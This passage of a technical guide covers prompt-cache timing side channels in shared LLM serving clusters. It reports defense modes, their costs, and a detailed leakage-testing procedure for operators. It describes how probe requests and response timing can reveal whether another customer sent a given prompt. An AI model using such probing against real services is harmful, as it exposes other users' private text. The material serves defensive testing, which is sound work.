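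The prediction mode also passed the test with the joining replica, with an upper bound of 0.074. When the attacker corrected for changes in load, the bound for long hits on two replicas was 0.022 in the prediction mode and 0.018 in the execution mode, compared with 0.446 without protection. An attacker inside the victim's account picking the right text from eight candidates succeeded in 11.5% and 10.6% of trials, close to the 12.5% expected by chance.

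The execution mode failed on a mixture-of-experts model until Sun and Xiao changed it. In such a model, the time for a step depends on the text's content as well as its token count, so a substitute of the same length can still take a different amount of time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B at light load, the unmodified mode left an advantage of 0.68 to 0.80, compared with 0.84 without protection.

One fix recomputes the cached text as dummy tokens, which loses the computation that the cache hit would have saved. Another holds each reply for as long as the slowest of several kinds of text would take. The prediction mode can use the slowest step times observed for the prompt's kind of text. With these changes, all 27 upper bounds were within noise, and none was above 0.094. These tests used only natural language, code and repeated tokens, so operators of mixture-of-experts models should test with their own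 kinds of text.

Both modes also stayed within noise on a 32-billion-parameter model that used two GPUs per replica, though Sun and Xiao ran each only once. They did not test replicas that span several machines.

### What it costs in throughput and delay

The prediction mode keeps almost all the capacity that a shared cache provides. These are the throughputs of saturated two-replica clusters, relative to a cluster without protection:

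| Workload | Prediction mode | Execution mode | Fresh salt for every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly conversations | 0.984 | 0.477 | 0.381 |
| More shared documents | 0.977 | 0.512 | 0.434 |
| Mooncake trace | 0.984 | 0.750 | 0.720 |

Fresh salts are the fairest comparison because they also isolate every request. Isolating by account protects less, yet it kept only 94.5% and 80.2% of the throughput on the first two workloads.

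The execution mode is much slower partly because substitutes can't use their own cached text. If a share H of all prompt tokens is reusable, perfect reuse gives 1/(1 − H) times the throughput of fresh salts, but the execution mode gives at most 1 + H times. With H at 0.6, these limits are 2.5 and 1.6. In the conversation workload, 18% of the tokens the replicas computed were also for dummies, because there was no suitable substitute.

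Longer queues contain more possible substitutes. Sun and Xiao raised the load on eight replicas, seven of them emulated, from about 6 to 19 requests in progress per replica. An improved version of the execution mode then recovered 34% of the throughput lost to fresh salts, up from 5%.

The prediction mode's main drawback is delay. On the conversation workload, it held hits for an average of 340 milliseconds and misses for 19. At light load, this added 0.35 to 0.46 seconds to the 90th-percentile time to first token. Sun and Xiao measured how many requests per second each system could handle while 90% of them met a latency target. The prediction mode couldn't meet a 0.5-second target at any tested rate on the conversation workload or the one with more shared documents. With targets of 1.25 seconds or more, it handled 93% to 98% as many conversation requests per second as the unprotected cluster.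 The execution mode added 1.2 to 2.8 seconds to the 90th-percentile time because its extra computation lengthened the queues.

Much of this slowdown comes from hiding a user's own earlier messages, which supply most of the reusable text in the conversation workload. When Sun and Xiao made each conversation a sharing group, the execution mode's throughput rose to 1.015 times that of the unprotected cluster in one run, effectively no loss, and a second run gave nearly the same result. The same grouping should remove much of the prediction mode's delay, because the cluster could then return answers to follow-up questions as soon as they were ready. An operator should therefore make each conversation a sharing group unless its turns need protection from one another.

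The prediction mode loses somewhat more throughput on larger clusters. In tests that included probes, it kept 95% to 97% of unprotected throughput on two to eight replicas and about 96% on 16 and 32 emulated replicas. Sun and Xiao estimate that it would keep 85% to 86% on 4,096 replicas, based on a simulation that assumes unlimited cache memory.

### Any benefit a customer can observe is also a signal

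Isonomy hides a hit from the customer whose request uses it, but the saved time still exists. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao prove a limit on how much of that saving customers can receive without a leak. Suppose k other accounts have sent a text, and the service allows an advantage of at most ε for detecting any one of them. If a measure of benefit, such as average latency up to a timeout, can vary by at most R, then:

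customer's gain from the shared text ≤ R × k × ε

With a timeout of 2 seconds, one other account and an advantage of 0.01, Alice's text can reduce Bob's average latency by at most 0.02 seconds. With an advantage of zero, it can't reduce his average latency at all.

The proof replaces the text in the other accounts' requests with fresh random text, one account at a time. By assumption, each replacement changes what Bob can observe by at most ε. After k replacements, nobody else has sent the text and Bob can't benefit from it, so his original benefit was at most the total change. The provider can't avoid this limit with a better delay rule, because the proof covers everything Bob can observe.

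The limit is loose for popular text. If 500 accounts send the same template, the formula allows a gain of 10 seconds, which is more than the whole 2-second range, so the limit has no effect. This fits the argument for sharing public templates openly. But text that only one other customer has sent can't save Bob much time without also revealing that customer.

Isonomy accepts this limit for the request itself. Bob waits as long and pays as much as he would after a miss, while the provider can serve more requests on the same GPUs. But in the prediction mode, Bob's hit still speeds up the requests queued behind it. Sun and Xiao could detect a hit from those requests alone on single vLLM and SGLang replicas, with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99, no matter how well the service disguised the probe's own reply.

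Random delays are a poor way to hide cache hits. On an idle vLLM replica, Sun and Xiao had to add delays averaging 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to every response to reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1. The attacker can average over several requests, so the noise has to be many times larger than the time a cache hit saves.

On a single replica, a provider could in principle remove the leak. It would simulate the schedule as if there were no hits between customers, skip the cached work, and leave the GPU idle until the simulated step ended. This would save some energy, but no customer would be served sooner. Because the exact duration of the skipped work is unknown, the GPU would also have to pause slightly longer than that work was likely to take. In an illustration with a fully loaded L40S GPU, these pauses used up the saving from one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds. Sun and Xiao have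 not extended the single-replica proof to several replicas.

### When Isonomy's assumption is reasonable

Isonomy is meant for services whose clients can't detect one another's load. That seems plausible for a large service, since Sun and Xiao found no sign of such effects on three commercial ones. A large service could also gain capacity without an obvious leak, because the limit on customers' gains grows with the number of other accounts. Thousands of hits could shorten queues overall even if each one barely changes what another client observes.

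A small cluster with quiet hours is much less likely to qualify. A cluster that fails a load-visibility test needs separate salts instead. The test is still necessary with the execution mode, because a hit can change which waiting request becomes the substitute and starts early.

Checking a probe's own time and other requests' times separately can miss a leak that appears only when the two are combined. Suppose the other requests are fast or slow with equal probability, and the probe matches their speed on a cache hit but has the opposite speed on a miss. Either measurement alone looks random, but comparing them reveals every hit. Sun and Xiao give an example of this kind in *Isonomy* and prove a stricter condition that covers combined observations. An operator's test should let the attacker use both measurements together.

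The evidence is limited because Sun and Xiao wrote both *Isonomy* and *Where the Savings Go* and ran the comparisons with CacheSolidarity and Mirage themselves. No independent replication of either paper appears to have been published by early December 2026.

For an operator with a suitable cluster, the choice between the prediction mode and isolation by account depends on how much text customers share. If most reuse happens within conversations, a load that fills 20 unprotected replicas would need about 20.3 with the prediction mode and 21.2 with isolation by account, at the measured throughputs. Saving less than one replica hardly justifies a custom gateway and scheduler unless users of the same account also need protection from one another. With more shared documents, the same load would need about 20.5 replicas with the prediction mode and 24.9 with isolation, a saving of more than four.

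## Test the cluster for leakage

One lost label or changed default can break either isolation or hidden hits, so an operator should test the running cluster before relying on them. The test requires a few test accounts, random text and access to the routing logs. The operator first checks where probes go, which is easy to measure, and then checks response times.

### Set up matched trials

The trials follow the design that Sun and Xiao used in *Isonomy*. Each trial uses a new victim account and a new probe account, both belonging to the operator. A random draw decides whether the victim sends the prefix that the probe will repeat (a hit trial) or a different prefix of the same length (a miss trial). Sun and Xiao call these the hit world and the miss world.

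The victim has to send a request in miss trials too. Otherwise, its replica would be busier only in hit trials, and the test would detect the victim's load instead of its cached text.

Gu and colleagues made their prompts from random letters separated by spaces, which common tokenizers count as one token each. The chance that two such prompts share their first 15 tokens is below 10⁻²⁵, so a probe won't match a real customer's prompt by accident. If the model's speed depends on content, the operator can start each prompt with a few dozen random letters, enough to prevent accidental cache reuse, and continue with ordinary text.

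Every run also needs two controls. Probes from the victim's own sharing group should find the cached text, which shows that the test can detect a hit. Requests that each carry a fresh salt should show no difference between hit and miss trials.

### Compare where the probes go

For each trial, the operator looks up which replica served the victim and which served the probe. In the rebuilt CacheSolidarity cluster with two replicas, the probes went to these places:

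| | Victim's replica | Other replica |
|---|---|---|
| Hit trials | 98% | 2% |
| Miss trials | 73% | 27% |

Someone who could see both replicas would guess "hit" whenever they were the same. That guess is right in 98% of hit trials and 27% of miss trials, or 62.5% overall, which is an advantage of 0.25 without using timing. Assuming that the replicas match in 50% of miss trials, because there are two of them, would give an advantage of 0.48, almost twice the true figure. That assumption fails because the victim's request changes the load, which affects where a miss goes.

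For any number of replicas, the formula is:

placement advantage = ½ × sum of |share in hit trials − share in miss trials|

On larger clusters, the sum can run over the victim's replica and the other replicas in order of load. With shares like those above, the 95% margin of error is about 0.05 for 400 trials of each kind and about 0.09 for 100. The test works best under light load, because long queues can override a match and hide what the index contains.

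If the router keeps sharing groups apart, the two shares should agree within the margin. A larger difference means the router matched text it should have ignored, even if the engine's salt prevented any reuse. Most clients can't see which replica handled a request, so they can't use the 0.25 directly and have to infer the placement from response times, which is easier at some times than others.

### Test the response times

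The timing test uses the same trials, with one probe for each new prefix. The operator fits the cutoff time on half of the trials and scores it on the other half, because a cutoff that happened to fit the noise in the first half would score too well there.

Suppose the operator runs 1,000 probes per world. In the half kept for scoring, the cutoff classifies 290 of 500 hits and 230 of 500 misses as hits, so the advantage is 58% − 46%, or 0.12. To get an upper bound, the operator repeatedly resamples the scored trials with replacement and recalculates the advantage each time. The 95th percentile of these values is about 0.17, well above the noise bound of 0.088, so this cluster leaks.

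An operator can simulate the noise bound for any sample size. Since only the order of the times matters, the simulation can draw random numbers from the same distribution for hits and misses. Sun and Xiao report these values:

| Probes per world | Noise bound |
|---|---|
| About 200 | 0.19 to 0.20 |
| About 600 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.088 |
| 1,600 | 0.069 |
| 7,400 | 0.029 |

Halving the noise bound takes about four times as many probes. A run with 1,000 probes per world sends 4,000 requests, including the victim's. With 7,168-token prefixes and no reuse, those requests total about 29 million tokens and take roughly 36 minutes of prefill on one L40S GPU. A run with 7,400 probes per world takes about four and a half hours. Because the probes add so much work, the operator should measure throughput separately.

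A result within the noise bound doesn't prove that the cluster is safe. If the errors are roughly normal, the test misses a leak half the size of the noise bound about half the time. With 1,000 probes per world, that is a leak of 0.044. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Gu and colleagues used, can serve as a second check because it compares the whole distributions and can catch patterns that a single cutoff misses.

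The operator should therefore decide in advance how large a leak is acceptable and require the upper bound to stay below that limit. If the limit is 0.05, a cluster with no leak needs about 3,100 probes per world to pass 95% of the time. The choice of limit can change the result. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) tested for a known flaw that changes a cryptographic program's running time by about 20 processor cycles. Its method reported the flaw under a strict limit but not under one of 100 nanoseconds, which some researchers consider the smallest difference an attacker on a local network could exploit.

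One common cause of false alarms is treating related measurements as independent. Dunsche and colleagues reanalyzed data in which an older tool had reported a leak that a review of the code couldn't confirm. Successive measurements were strongly correlated, which made the noise look smaller than it was. On a cluster, a burst of 16 requests should count as one trial, and hit and miss trials should run in random order so that a busy hour affects both.

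The second cause is running many tests, since about one in 20 will exceed its noise bound by chance. Sun and Xiao saw this in 6 of 134 results from their control, which used a fresh salt for every request so that there was nothing to find. The operator should repeat any test that exceeds its bound with new data before changing the cluster.

### Cover the conditions that can conceal a leak

| Condition | Mistake it prevents |
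|---|---|
| Two or more replicas | Approving a defense that works only when hits and misses join the same queue |
| Replicas joining, draining and restarting | Missing a leak that doesn't appear in steady traffic |
| Light and heavy load | Accepting a good average that includes an unsafe period |
| Long prefixes | Passing an unprotected cluster because short hits are hard to detect |
| Short prefixes | Missing a delay that holds short hits longer than misses |
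| Probes from the victim's account | Assuming that protection from outsiders also protects users from one another |
| Usage fields, bills and rate limits | Disguising a hit's timing but reporting it in the response |
| Requests queued behind the probe | Disguising the probe's own reply but not the time it saves others |

The operator should score each load level separately. The four-second hold that Sun and Xiao replayed met its limit of 0.10 over the whole run, but it would have had to last five seconds to meet that limit at every load level.

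Cache hits on short prefixes are a weak test for leakage on their own. In two sets of unprotected comparison runs, Sun and Xiao measured an advantage of at most 0.068 for 2,048-token hits.

**Joining replicas.** Probes have to arrive just as the replica returns, because probing at random times would average the leakage at that moment with the lower leakage at other times. Sun and Xiao repeatedly removed and returned a replica for 100 minutes to get enough trials.

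**Draining and restarting replicas** matters most on clusters with a shared KV store, because a restarted replica has an empty cache and looks up every request in the store. In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined three connectors between vLLM and such stores and found that none included the salt in its keys. In one test, an attacker on another replica used response times to pick a salted prompt out of 100 candidates with 93% accuracy.

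Cache-aware routing can hide this fault. The same researchers ran four replicas, two of which stored the model's weights at lower precision, with a shared store that didn't separate the two kinds' entries. When the router balanced load, 10% of requests reused an entry from a replica of the other kind, but almost none did when it kept each prefix on one replica, because requests then rarely needed the store. A cluster could therefore pass a test while its replicas are warm and start to leak after the next restart.

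**Usage fields.** The test fails if a request from one group reports any cached tokens for a new prefix that only a separate group has sent. One such result is enough, without statistical analysis. The operator should also compare the bill and the remaining rate limit after hits and misses, because a customer can detect a hit if cached tokens use up less of their allowance.

**Queued requests.** The load-visibility test that Sun and Xiao ran on commercial services also works on an operator's own cluster. They sent four short requests just before a prompt that was either long or 64 tokens, and 16 just after it, then compared the average times of the two groups.

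Some short requests should arrive later than the one directly behind the long prompt. On a single replica that serves requests one at a time, the request directly behind the long prompt has the longest extra wait. With two idle replicas, the long prompt can occupy one while the next request runs undisturbed on the other. If ordinary traffic then fills the second replica, a later request has to wait. Some requests should also share a cached prefix with the long prompt, as in the commercial tests.

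### Replay traffic before turning on affinity

Before enabling cache-aware routing, an operator should run the shadow replay that Cheng recommends, which compares the new routing with the existing balancer on a copy of real traffic. The comparison should include the share of failed requests as well as hit rates, load and latency.

Calculating hit rates is a poor substitute for measuring them. Cheng tried to predict them from the cache size and each customer's request rate, and half of the predictions were off by more than 14 percentage points. Cluster size also had an unexpected effect in a test with a few very busy synthetic customers. With total traffic held constant, affinity raised the hit rate from 14% to 70% on 30 replicas, but only from 24% to 32% on 60, where it did not increase capacity.

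The replay should use the same salts and sharing groups as the planned service, because a replay with one shared cache would overstate the benefit. According to Cheng, the procedure doesn't require the content of requests. An operator can therefore replace customers' prompts with synthetic ones that keep the same lengths, timing and patterns of reuse. If the new routing performs better, the operator can then try it on a small share of live traffic, with a fallback to the old balancer if latency rises.

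### Trace a symptom to its cause

The operator should look for the cause of a failed test by changing one part of the path at a time. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers through the relay OpenRouter and found cache sharing between accounts in the relay's default mode. The sharing stopped when customers called the provider directly or used their own provider keys through the relay. This suggests that the relay's shared credentials were the cause, but Sun and colleagues object that switching keys can also change the route, the scheduler and the pool of machines. The operator could distinguish these explanations by repeating the test with only the credential changed, then with only the label changed.

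| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test finds no hits even within one group | The prefix is too short or has expired, or the probe rarely reaches the holder | Use a longer prefix and a shorter wait, and check the routing log |
| Separate groups report cached tokens on the victim's replica | The salt is missing, or both groups have the same one | Create the salt on the server from the authenticated user |
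| They report cached tokens only on other replicas | The shared KV store ignores the salt | Add the salt to the store's keys, or give each group its own store |
| Customers share hits only through a relay | The relay uses one credential or overwrites the label | Pass a separate label through every relay, including on retries |
| No cached tokens, but placement differs | The router's index ignores the salt | Limit the index to each request's own group |
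| Timing leaks only when a replica joins | The router still matches hidden text, or the delay imitates a miss on the wrong replica | Limit the index, and time the reply by the replica a miss would have used |
| Short hits leak more than long ones | The delay holds short hits longer than misses | Base the delay on each request's expected miss time |
| Only probes from the victim's account succeed | The group covers the whole account | Use a group per user or conversation |
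| The probe's reply looks safe, but requests behind it reveal the hit | The hit shortens the queue | Stop reuse between groups with separate salts |
| The hit rate collapses after salting | The engine and router compute different keys | Make both use the same salt and hash |
| The hit rate rises, but the slowest replies get slower | Popular prefixes overload a few replicas | Spread the busiest customers, or return to cache-blind routing |

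### When to test again

Cached-token counts and placement are easy to check, so an operator can test them with every new release of the engine, router, gateway or KV store. Song, Cao and colleagues found that SGLang 0.5.20 kept salted requests apart in both the local cache and the shared store, while version 0.5.8.post1 reused 1,024 tokens between them. The same test is needed after changes to authentication, fallback routes or response fields.

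The timing test needs repeating after any change to the routing weights, load thresholds, queue order, batching or autoscaling rules. It also needs repeating after a change of model or GPU, because *CacheSolidarity* found that both affect how clearly cache hits stand out from misses. A lasting fall in traffic is another reason to repeat it, since lower traffic can make a previously hidden timing difference measurable.

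Cheng repeats the shadow replay after a change to the model, its numerical precision, the context length, batching, cache memory or the mix of active customers. The results for 30 and 60 replicas suggest adding cluster size to that list.
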